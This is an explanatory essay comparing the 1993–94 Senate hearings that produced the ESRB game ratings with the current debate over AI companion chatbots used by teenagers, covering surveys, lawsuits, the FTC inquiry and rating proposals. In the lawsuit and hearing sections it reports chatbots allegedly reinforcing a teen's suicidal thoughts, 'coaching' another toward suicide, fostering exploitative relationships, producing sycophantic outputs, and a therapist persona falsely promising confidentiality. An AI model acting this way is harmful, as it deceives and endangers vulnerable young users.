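# Would an ESRB-style industry age rating suit AI companions marketed to teenagers?

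## The 1993 Senate hearings and the creation of the ESRB

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates video games in the United States by the age for which it judges them suitable. Next to the age rating, it prints content descriptors, short phrases naming what led to the rating, such as violence or sexual content. The game industry set up the board in 1994, after senators threatened to have the federal government rate games instead.

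AI companions are chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, whether or not companies sell them for that purpose. Teenagers use them, and the companies that run them could in principle respond to public worry as the game companies did, by founding a board to rate their own products. Whether that would help depends partly on why the game companies acted when they did and what power they had over one another, both of which go back to a dispute between two console makers.

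### Sega against Nintendo

By the end of the 1980s, Nintendo dominated the American console market. It sold itself to families. Other companies needed its permission to publish games for its consoles, and it used that power to keep out gore, sexual content, swearing and even religious symbols. Its rival Sega brought a more powerful console, the Genesis, to the United States in August 1989 and advertised it with the line "Sega Genesis does what Nintendon't". The Digital Antiquarian's history *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021) attributes Sega's rise partly to edgier and often more violent games. Sega marketed them to adolescents slightly older than the typical Nintendo player.

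Sega's position in the American market by 1993 is less certain than many retellings suggest. Some give it 65 percent of the market as early as 1992. The Digital Antiquarian puts Sega and Nintendo only near parity that year, and an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times in January 1994 called Sega the number one seller. Sega most likely drew level in 1992 and edged ahead around the end of 1993, which would mean that the Senate took up the matter when the two companies were closest in sales.

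Two games drew the senators' attention. One was Mortal Kombat, a 1992 arcade hit in which digitized images of real actors fought each other. The winner could kill the loser with a "fatality", such as tearing out the heart or pulling off the head with the spine attached. When Acclaim published the game for home consoles on September 13, 1993, Nintendo made Acclaim replace the blood with sweat and remove the fatalities. Sega allowed the gore, but players had to enter a simple, widely known code to see it. Over the next two months, Acclaim sold about two million copies for Sega's Genesis and one million for Nintendo's console. (Some accounts give a ratio of five to one, but the cartridge counts for those months do not support it.) Nintendo's managers now had evidence that their family-friendly rules reduced sales, and they began to argue about whether to keep them.

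Night Trap was an interactive film that Sega sold on disc for a Genesis add-on. Vampire-like intruders attack a group of young women at a sleepover, and the player watches through surveillance cameras and springs traps to catch the intruders. If the player does badly, the intruders seize a woman in her nightclothes and drain her blood. In May 1993 British film censors restricted the game to people aged 15 and over, the first time they had set that limit for a video game. That summer, the Christian Science Monitor's *Warning* reported on a check of a Toys "R" Us store near Pittsburgh, where the game was unlabeled and within reach of small children.

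In early 1993 the Better Business Bureau's Children's Advertising Review Unit had already warned Sega and Nintendo that politicians were looking at the content of games. Sega responded by creating a Videogame Rating Council. *Prologue and Part 1*, the opening of the ESRB's own oral history, dates the council to June 1993, while other accounts say August or September. The dates probably differ because Sega founded the council before putting labels on boxes, since it told the Senate that it had finished introducing the program in September.

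The council had three labels: GA for general audiences, MA-13 for mature audiences of 13 and over, and MA-17 for games unsuitable for anyone under 17. Arthur Pober, an educator who also worked for the Children's Advertising Review Unit, ran it with a panel of outside experts in fields such as child psychology and education. Sega paid the experts a small fee per game. The council rated Mortal Kombat MA-13, and rated Night Trap MA-17 only after it had been on sale for most of a year. Sega of America (1993) pointed out in a press release of December 1, 1993 that more than 90 percent of its games carried the GA label, and invited the rest of the industry to follow its example. Nintendo had no labels and did not want Sega's, relying instead on its content rules.

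### The hearing of December 9, 1993

Joseph Lieberman, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said he first heard of Mortal Kombat from his chief of staff, whose nine-year-old son had asked for it. Tom Zito, whose company made Night Trap, suspected instead that Nintendo or its lobbyists had shown Lieberman what Sega was selling. Perrin Kaplan, then a marketing executive at Nintendo, later gave Vice (2016) an account that partly supports Zito. Kaplan said Nintendo had invited Lieberman to visit months before the hearings, when nobody knew there would be any, and had sat him down with a Mario game. Nintendo may not have started the inquiry, but once Lieberman announced the hearings, the company helped steer it by making sure the senators knew about Night Trap. It also leaked the game to journalists to draw attention away from itself.

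Lieberman announced his plans on December 1 and held the hearing eight days later with Herb Kohl, a Democrat from Wisconsin. Kohl chaired the subcommittee on juvenile justice, and Lieberman chaired the one on government regulation. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Rating video games*, covers this hearing and two more, on March 4 and July 29, 1994. The hearings dealt with violent content, and to a lesser degree sexual content, that reached children without any warning to their parents. Marketing to children was one of several charges. The national mood also mattered, as violent crime was near its peak in 1993 and the senators had just passed a bill to take handguns away from minors.

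Congress was between sessions, so only three senators came. The third was Byron Dorgan of North Dakota. They heard first from critics of the industry. Eugene Provenzo, a professor of education, told them that violence was the main theme of 40 of the 47 popular games he had studied. Parker Page, who led a group concerned with children's television, was more careful and conceded that research on games was thin and out of date, but expected it to turn out like the research on television.

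An hour before the hearing, a coalition of game makers and retailers had announced that it would develop a rating system for the whole industry. Kohl took this as an admission that games could harm children, since otherwise the industry would not be willing to rate them. The inference is weak, because a company that fears a law has reason to offer labels whether or not it believes its products do harm. Lieberman was less impressed. He called a rating system the least the industry could do and thought it would be far better to leave the worst violence out. He also said that for a system to be credible, someone had to decide who would do the rating and whether every manufacturer would take part. Companies must not use a violent rating as a selling point, he added, and manufacturers should penalize shops that sold games to children below the stated age.

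Lieberman pressed the charge about marketing by playing a television advertisement for Sega's version of Mortal Kombat, which was labeled for players 13 and over. In the advertisement, a boy wins the respect of his peers through the game. The Associated Press wrote in the Roanoke Times' *Vid-Game Promises Doubted* (1993) that the boy could easily have been younger than 13. Bill White, Sega's vice president for marketing, answered that Sega had directed the advertisement at teenagers and kept it off children's programs, and said he did not know the actor's age. Lieberman called the rating system a "fig leaf" for other misconduct unless Sega enforced it better.

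Lieberman also cited a Sega brochure that offered Night Trap beside a football game and a Spider-Man game. White said the brochure predated the full rating system. When Lieberman raised a magazine advertisement in which another publisher promoted Splatterhouse 3 as "the kind of game ratings systems were invented for", White replied that Sega had no control over what independent publishers said. Testimony a little later from Howard Lincoln, the senior vice president who effectively ran Nintendo's American branch with its president, weakened that answer. Lincoln told the senators that he had found an offensive advertisement by a Nintendo licensee that morning, and that the licensee would be in breach of its contract with Nintendo unless it withdrew the advertisement. A console maker could evidently police other companies' advertising if it wrote that power into its licenses.

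Lincoln and White then argued in front of the committee over who played video games. White wanted the senators to treat games like films, as a medium with something for every age. He said that the average user of Sega's disc add-on was almost 22 and the average Genesis user almost 19. Lincoln, White's boss until a few months earlier, said he could not sit there and let the senators be told that the market had shifted from children to adults. He called it nonsense that Night Trap was meant for adults. Small children had bought it at Toys "R" Us, he said, and Sega had adopted ratings only when it "started getting heat". White showed a tape of violent games for Nintendo's console that had no warning labels.

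Each man had a point. White's averages were compatible with a great many young players, and by White's own figures children under 13 could make up nearly 30 percent of Genesis users. Lincoln was right that Night Trap had gone on sale without a rating, but wrong to imply that Sega acted only after the senators did, since its council existed by the summer. And Lincoln's promise that Night Trap would never appear on a Nintendo system cost Nintendo nothing, because its console had no disc drive. (The game did come out on the Nintendo Switch decades later, as Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026) recalls.)

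Lieberman criticized the "Justifier", a plastic revolver that came with the Sega version of Lethal Enforcers. *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games* (Walsh, 1993), published the following week, reports that White countered by showing a Nintendo accessory that looked like a bazooka. Lieberman said that neither belonged in the hands of children.

Kohl asked both men whether they could guarantee that children would not see games meant for adults, and both said no. Kohl then gave the industry the warning people remember the hearing for: "if you don't do something about it, we will."

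Later writers have criticized the senators' account of Night Trap. Dorgan called it "an effort to trap and kill women", although the player's task is to protect them. Steven L. Kent, a historian of video games, wrote that the transcripts make it hard to believe that anyone at the hearings had played it. This is a little unfair to Lieberman, whose opening statement correctly described the aim as keeping hooded men from killing the women. He objected to the scene shown when the player loses. White replied that the senators had taken the scene out of context, but that did not settle whether a child should see it. Still, the senators made a clumsy and rather tame game sound far more brutal than it was, and the publicity increased its sales. Zito said that he sold 50,000 copies in the week after the hearing.

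Shops then voluntarily did what the senators had asked. In mid-December, Toys "R" Us took Night Trap off its shelves. In January 1994, Sega said it would stop selling the game and release a new version once the industry had a rating system, according to Stars and Stripes (1994). Mortal Kombat, which sold far better, stayed on sale.

### The threat of a federal commission

On February 3, 1994, Lieberman, Kohl and Dorgan put their warning into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994). It would have created a five-member Interactive Entertainment Rating Commission. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, no more than three from one party. For the first year, the commission would work with the industry on a voluntary system for telling buyers what a game contained. It would then judge whether the industry's standards were adequate. From then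 on, it could issue regulations requiring manufacturers and sellers to give adequate information about violence or sexually explicit content.

The bill would have given the commission narrower powers than the speeches at the hearing suggested. The commission could have required labels, but it could not have banned games or changed their content. According to Mental Floss' *‘Finish Him!’*, Lieberman would have preferred a ban but saw that it would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. (The Supreme Court did not rule that this protection covers video games until 2011.) The commission would also have been temporary, although some later accounts describe it as a permanent regulator. It would have had to close by December 31, 1996, or earlier if it found the industry's own standards good enough. If Congress had passed the bill in mid-1994, the commission would have had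 about a year and a half to regulate.

Competitors who meet to agree on how they will sell their products risk breaking antitrust law, so one clause of the bill exempted game companies that met to draw up voluntary labeling guidelines. The exemption did not cover any agreement that led to a boycott. Congress never passed the bill, and the companies built their system without this protection.

The sponsors openly hoped not to need the law, and said they would withdraw it if the game makers policed themselves. Lieberman kept it pending until they did. This gave the companies a deadline and a standard to meet. A member of Lieberman's staff had already described the standard at an industry meeting in Las Vegas in January, saying that the rating board had to be independent and "insulated from market pressures in a way the public can trust".

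### How the industry built its board

The Software Publishers Association, a trade group made up mostly of personal computer software companies, had organized that meeting during a large electronics fair. One participant remembered people screaming at each other around a table. Some companies wanted to dare the senators to pass a law that might well be unconstitutional. Others accepted ratings but did not trust the association to run them.

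Jack Heistand, a senior vice president at the publisher Electronic Arts, called a smaller meeting at the same fair and left the association out. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* lists five console makers at the meeting (Sega, Nintendo, Atari, Philips and 3DO) and two game publishers, Acclaim and Electronic Arts. None of the console makers would accept a rival as chairman, so they chose Heistand. Together, the console makers could make ratings universal on their machines, because a publisher needed a console maker's license to sell a game for its machine. If they all refused unrated games, a publisher who objected could sell only for the personal computer.

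Nintendo refused to extend Sega's rating system, although it already worked and was the obvious one to build on. Pober recalled that Lincoln "was not going to be part of any group created by Sega". The companies therefore started from scratch, which also let them design a more detailed system than Sega's three labels. They then asked Pober, Sega's old expert, to run the new board under a name that Nintendo could accept.

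Heistand presented the plan at the second hearing, on March 4, 1994. Sega sent another executive in place of White, and Lincoln told the senators that Nintendo did not see ratings as a "competitive issue". Television Digest (1994), a trade newsletter, described what the companies promised. An independent board of educators, parents, child development experts and others would rate games, and the rating would appear on packaging and in advertisements with a few descriptive words. Publishers would have to submit their most extreme content and would face "tough sanctions" if they got a milder rating by hiding any of it. Under a voluntary advertising code, companies would also cast actors of a suitable age and buy air time to match the intended audience. The code seems clearly to have been a response to the Mortal Kombat advertisement.

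Retailers also put pressure on publishers to have their games rated. Executives from Wal-Mart and Toys "R" Us told the senators that they would not stock unrated games, and the software chain Babbage's thought it very unlikely that it would stock them. No law required publishers to submit games for rating, but those that didn't would lose access to the largest shops as well as to the consoles.

When Lieberman asked what the new trade group would do about the content of games, Heistand held firm, answering that it could no more dictate content than the booksellers' association could tell a publisher what to print. Lieberman objected that the hearing would have been unnecessary if the industry had shown more self-restraint, but he did not press the point. The senators, who had first asked for less violence, were now settling for better information about it.

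The seven companies made about 60 percent of the video game software sold in the United States. Sources give different figures, mainly because they count different groups. White had claimed in December that publishers with over 90 percent of the market backed the idea of a rating system, which was a much looser commitment. The Digital Antiquarian gives the 60 percent figure for the twelve companies that founded the permanent trade association, the Interactive Digital Software Association, while in July a lawyer on Lieberman's staff put that association's share at 60 to 80 percent. Sources also differ on when the association was founded, with dates between April and July 1994. April is the better answer because Heistand told reporters in March that the group essentially existed already and was only waiting for a trademark search on its name. The association presented its rating board to the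 Senate in July.

### What the board offered in July 1994

The association introduced the ESRB at the third hearing, on July 29, 1994. It had spent more than a million dollars on the ratings and planned for the board to support itself by charging publishers $500 a game. Panels of three people with no ties to the industry would choose among five ratings after viewing a tape or other samples of each game. The examples in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994), published the next day.

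| Rating | Suitable from age | What such a game might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Early Childhood | 3 | Nothing objectionable; for example, a game with Barney the Dinosaur |
| Kids to Adults | 6 | Cartoon-style violence |
| Teen | 13 | Graphic violence with very little blood, as in Street Fighter |
| Mature | 17 | Graphic violence like that of Mortal Kombat |
| Adults Only | 18 | Extremely graphic violence, or sexual themes such as those of Night Trap |

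Sega's council had rated Mortal Kombat for ages 13 and up, while the new scale put violence of that kind at 17. Part of the gap may be because Sega rated the game as sold, without the blood that a hidden code unlocked. Even so, the board that answered to the whole industry was at first stricter on the year's most disputed game than the council that answered to the game's seller.

The content descriptors were also new. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reported that the board would take them from four groups: violence, sexual themes, profanity, and a catch-all group that included gambling. An age rating alone was of little use to a parent who minded swearing but not cartoon fights, and the descriptors provided the missing detail.

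Industry officials expected 40 percent of the games sold that Christmas to carry a rating and nearly all of those sold the following autumn, but games already in the shops would stay unlabeled. The ratings also did not stop a child from buying any game. A Wal-Mart official said that asking for proof of age with each purchase would probably be "cumbersome". Regulators later gathered a good deal of evidence on whether shops asked for proof of age and whether publishers kept to the rules.

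Makers of computer games stayed out of the ESRB. The Software Publishers Association had set up a rival body that rated games from a questionnaire filled in by their developers. Its ratings showed levels of violence, sex and strong language but gave no ages. Lieberman questioned the body's representative closely, and Wal-Mart's witness warned that the same title might end up with two different ratings. But nobody could force computer games into the ESRB, because anyone could write and sell a program for a personal computer without asking the manufacturer. For the next five years, some computer games carried the ESRB's label, some carried the rival label, and many had no label. Computer games were then a small part of the market, and the senators were content with what the console makers had done, so they did not pursue the matter.

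Lieberman called the launch a turning point and said the sponsors would drop their bill once the ratings were in use. The board began its work in September 1994, and the senators held no further hearings on it. That month Acclaim released Mortal Kombat II for home consoles, and it was bloodier than the first game. This time Nintendo allowed all the violence, with an improvised label on the box warning that the game was not for players under 17. Lincoln had told the senators in December that ratings alone might bring an "open season" of more violent games, and his own company was among the first to allow one. In 1997 Lieberman complained that the system had not stopped producers from releasing very violent games, though it was never designed to do so.

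Self-regulation means that an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Congressional Digest's *Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB)* (2005) describes the ESRB as a self-regulatory body that applies and enforces standards the industry has adopted. Federman, who surveyed media ratings in five countries, observes that politicians and companies alike turn to ratings as a "middle ground" between government censorship and doing nothing. Co-regulation also falls between those two, but the law sets the duty and private bodies such as auditors do part of the checking. If Congress had ordered that every game carry a rating and left it to the ESRB to assign one, that would have been co-regulation. Instead, the industry regulated itself in 1994 under threat of a law, and the threat lapsed once the board was running.

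## How AI companions reached teenagers and then Congress

The ESRB's first panels could judge a game from a tape because its programmers had already written every line of dialogue and every way to lose. An AI companion instead runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The model composes each reply during the chat, using what the user has typed so far and instructions describing the character it should play. It gives some kind of answer to anything the user types.

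Other features make the exchange resemble a relationship. Users pick a persona or write one themselves. On Character.AI, the best-known service of this kind, they create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Many apps store details from earlier chats and feed them back to the model, so a companion can bring up on Tuesday an exam the user dreaded on Monday. Some also start conversations by sending a notification to the user's phone. A fighter in Mortal Kombat had none of these features, behaved the same way with every player and appeared only when someone turned on the console.

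### How many teenagers use them

Companies sell Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI as companions. They offer ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as general assistants for searching, writing and homework, but users can also talk to these about a bad day. In practice the two uses overlap. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told a reporter for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he practices test questions with chatbots. When he was afraid of failing a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

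Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, a widely quoted figure, and that 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, including 13 percent who did so daily. Before answering, respondents read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal, unlike assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. The definition gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and included ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers.

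The 72 percent figure is probably too high. Robb told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. A Pew Research Center survey a few months later, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 64 percent of 1,458 teenagers used chatbots of any kind, a smaller share than had supposedly used a companion. Only 16 percent had used one for casual conversation, and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Pew also found that 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9 percent used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

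The two surveys differ less on what teenagers do with chatbots than on how many use a "companion". In Robb and Mann's sample, 12 percent used companions for emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's. Nine percent used them as a friend or best friend, and 8 percent for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. A third reported at least one social use, such as these or practicing conversation. Emotional use was therefore limited to a minority in 2025, though 8 percent of Americans that age is more than a million people. Among those who had tried a companion, 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with it, and 6 percent spent less.

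The 2026 surveys are mostly about AI in general and also cover younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives results from March. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, published *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) in October. A survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, appeared the same month, and NPR covered it.

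| Survey | Who answered | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 | 67% had used AI chatbots; 37% of those who used any AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 | 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly |
| JED Foundation, October 2026 | 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 | 90% had used a chatbot; nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in distress |

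The JED figure is probably higher because it came from students in schools and included schoolwork, while the Youth AI Safety Institute counted only free time. In the March survey, about a third of all the children surveyed had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with Pew's 12 percent who got emotional support from it. The size of any increase is uncertain because "discussing your feelings or personal problems" is broader than getting emotional support. Asked where they would take such problems first, 56 percent of children chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

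### Did companies aim companions at minors?

Most of the evidence for deliberate targeting concerns Character.AI, which allowed users as young as 13. Robb and Mann describe it as explicitly marketed to children that young. A mother who later testified to the Senate as "Jane Doe" said Apple's app store had offered it as "fun and safe" with an age rating of 12 and over, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025).

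Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, went further, alleging in a lawsuit that the company had built the service to entice children. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists the examples: chatbots modeled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, and Disney's demand that the company remove Disney-owned characters. Preschoolers watch those shows, so the examples point to children well below the service's minimum age.

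But Character.AI's users could make such characters themselves. Harrison Dupré writes in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026) that the company's founders spoke openly about letting users work out what the service was for. A Bluey chatbot is good evidence that the company hosted something attractive to small children, but much weaker evidence that anyone there designed it for them. Bill White of Sega made a similar defense in 1993 about other publishers' advertisements. The defense is less persuasive from Character.AI, which ran the characters on its own service and could take them down.

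The company certainly knew that it had young users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a coalition of states told a court that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious safety risks. State attorneys general later counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The count of minors may well be too low, since a child can enter a false date of birth. But it shows only that minors used a service that was open to 13-year-olds. None of this evidence is as direct as the Mortal Kombat advertisement that Lieberman played in 1993. The families who sued Character.AI later settled, so no jury will see the company's internal papers in those cases.

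Many teenagers presumably started using general assistants for homework or amusement and later found that they could also confide in them. When Common Sense Media asked children in March 2026 which AI they used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT and 24 percent one of Google's tools, and no app sold as a companion was among the products it listed. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13, while Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Some companion apps officially admit only adults, but Robb and Mann found that they rely on users to state their own age. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. A rule against marketing companions to minors could change how companies describe their products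 in app stores, but it would do little about teenagers who open ChatGPT for schoolwork.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. Her suit and a later one by Jane Doe named the company, its founders and Google, according to CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. Google had close ties to the company and had paid $2.7 billion in a deal with it that year.

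Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She objected to the whole relationship, which had built up over many conversations, and not just to a single reply that a filter might have caught. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the suit (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Other families also sued, including the parents of a 17-year-old known in court as J.F. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech.

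The second case extended the dispute beyond companion apps to a general assistant, ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They claimed that over months ChatGPT, which OpenAI sold as a tool, had become something else for their son. In his *Written Testimony* (2025) to the Senate, Matthew Raine later said of his son that ChatGPT "spent months coaching him towards suicide". OpenAI denied in court that its product had caused the death.

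### The FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers who use them as companions. It sent letters to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), OpenAI and xAI (Ortutay, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, 2025). Only Character Technologies focused mainly on companions. The others ran search engines, social networks or general assistants, so the agency was evidently concerned with what the products could do, whatever their makers called them.

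The FTC used its power to demand information from companies for a study without accusing any of them of breaking the law. Companies must answer, but the demand does not require them to change their products. Such studies can take years. The agency ordered similar information from social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

Five days after the FTC's announcement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held a hearing that Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls the first major one by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) is the official record. Garcia and Raine testified, as did Jane Doe, whose son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media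 and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, and no company sent a witness.

Garcia told the senators that safety had never been the company's goal: "It was to win a race for profit." IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that the witnesses asked for safety testing and possibly for age assurance (checking or estimating a user's age). On the same day, another family sued Character.AI over the suicide of their 13-year-old child.

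The testimony showed how the parents understood what had happened and put many details on the public record. It could not settle whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, because all three parents were suing and nobody at the hearing spoke for the defendants. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told a reporter for NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer.

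### Character.AI closes its chats to minors, then fails

Character.AI made the largest change. In late October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters, and it put the ban into effect the following month. The company called the steps "more conservative than our peers", a comparison that Giella quotes. In early 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Meta had barred minors from its chatbots as well. (Meta's step applied to its AI characters and left its general assistant open to teenagers.)

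In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Character Technologies. They demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned of possible civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. (A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with users and validate them instead of challenging what they think.) In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with the families for an undisclosed sum. Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identifies the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot.

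The settlement ended the families' cases without a verdict, so it left open how much a company owes a teenager who becomes attached to its product. It also bound only those who signed it, so Kentucky could still go ahead. The Raines' suit against OpenAI was a separate matter.

Character Technologies, which investors had once valued at more than a billion dollars, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The lawsuits were only part of the cause. Harrison Dupré notes that legal fees were significant, but also that the company had always struggled to make a profit and earned too little to cover the cost of running its models.

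In November the company chose a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, to open the bidding at $10 million for its app and user data, including records of private conversations. It tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to identify the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

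For example, two consumer groups had tested a Character.AI chatbot with a therapist persona, and it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). But the company's terms of service gave it a perpetual and transferable license to use what people typed.

In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That addressed part of the states' complaint about privacy, but not their October warning that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them.

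### The order of events beside 1993 and 1994

Congress took up video games within three months of Mortal Kombat's release for home consoles. Chatbots reached the courts before they reached Congress. By the time Garcia testified, her lawsuit was almost eleven months old, and the FTC and several states had opened inquiries.

The witnesses also differed. In 1993 Kohl could question executives from Sega and Nintendo, and both admitted that they could not keep adult games away from children. In 2025 the senators heard from bereaved parents, whose testimony was far graver than anything said about Night Trap, but they had no executive to press for an admission or a promise.

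The senators threatening the game companies could also drop their bill once games carried ratings. No senator can call off a family's lawsuit or an action by a state attorney general. A rating board for AI companions would therefore give its founders less relief than the ESRB gave the game companies, so they would have less reason to fund it.

The game industry responded with a common plan less than three months after the first hearing, while the AI companies each made their own changes and issued their own statements. Character.AI's remark about its peers resembles Sega's December 1993 press release about its own labels, but by the next month Sega and Nintendo were planning a shared system.

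## The case for an industry rating body

Most of the argument for a shared rating has come from people outside the AI companies. Kevin Frazier makes it at length in *A Voluntary AI Rating System Can Balance Innovation and Consumer Protection*, an article in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes. The article most likely dates from late 2025, since he mentions a bill on children's companions that California's governor vetoed that year. Frazier was a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas when he gave a House subcommittee his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). He also has a post at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which published his warning that if states keep regulating out of fear, "the nation's AI hopes will drown in red tape".

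Frazier's model is the film rating system of the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body. He says film-makers in the 1960s faced a different moral code in each place they wanted to show a film, and responded with one voluntary label for the whole country. The ESRB gave games the same kind of label, so his argument applies to it almost unchanged.

### One label and many state laws

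Frazier starts with the cost of complying with different state laws. If two states each required AI companions for children to be factually accurate, their officials could still disagree about the right answer to a question on sexual identity, faith or politics, and a company operating in both might have to build two versions of its product. A large company can absorb that expense, but the average startup, by Frazier's figure, has $55,000 a month to run on. Laws aimed at powerful companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

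His other argument is that parents know less about a chatbot than its developer does. The developer knows which tests it ran and which ones the chatbot failed, while a parent sees an icon in an app store. Frazier thinks officials can already punish companies that lie. He cites Texas, whose attorney general reached a settlement with the AI company Pieces Technology after investigating its claims of accuracy. But he thinks consumers lack a common vocabulary for comparing products. A label would supply one and leave the design to the company, much as a nutrition label lists the sugar in a cereal without setting the recipe.

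Under the ProMarket proposal, a developer could voluntarily submit its model to an independent evaluator, who would test it against published criteria and award a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Frazier expects the label to attract customers and reduce the developer's legal risk. He leaves open whether independent experts or an industry coalition, like the one that sets security rules for payment cards, should write the ratings.

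These labels would promise more than the ESRB's do. "Child-safe" is a claim about how a chatbot will behave in future conversations, whereas an M ("Mature") rating does not guarantee that a game won't harm a 17-year-old. A company could cite the label in court as proof that it took care, but a bereaved family's lawyers could cite it as a broken promise, so the label could raise or lower the company's legal risk.

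State laws on AI companions differ. Laura Protzmann, a lawyer at BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for many industries, compares them in *AI Chatbot Companions* and expects companies to come under pressure to adopt uniform standards. California requires a companion to remind users it knows to be minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Washington will require the reminder every hour for minors from January 2027. Oregon lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation, and Georgia's law will allow penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation.

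Most of these differences, however, are matters of degree. A company that reminds every minor once an hour will comply with the timing rules in both California and Washington. It would be much harder to comply with two states' conflicting definitions of accuracy, but that example of Frazier's is hypothetical. So the differences do impose costs, but probably smaller ones so far than he suggests.

A voluntary label would also leave all these laws in force. It would save companies money only if legislators accepted it in place of their own rules, as Lieberman and his colleagues did in 1994, or if Congress overrode the states. Frazier himself says that ratings would complement regulation, so they would help parents more than companies.

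### The charge of moral panic

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, thinks legislators have misjudged the problem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026), Ambrose writes that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and compares worries about chatbots with earlier ones about television, video games and social media. Legislators had by then introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose objects that many of them reuse ideas from social media laws, such as age checks for everyone and outright bans, and urges lawmakers not to "react to moral panic".

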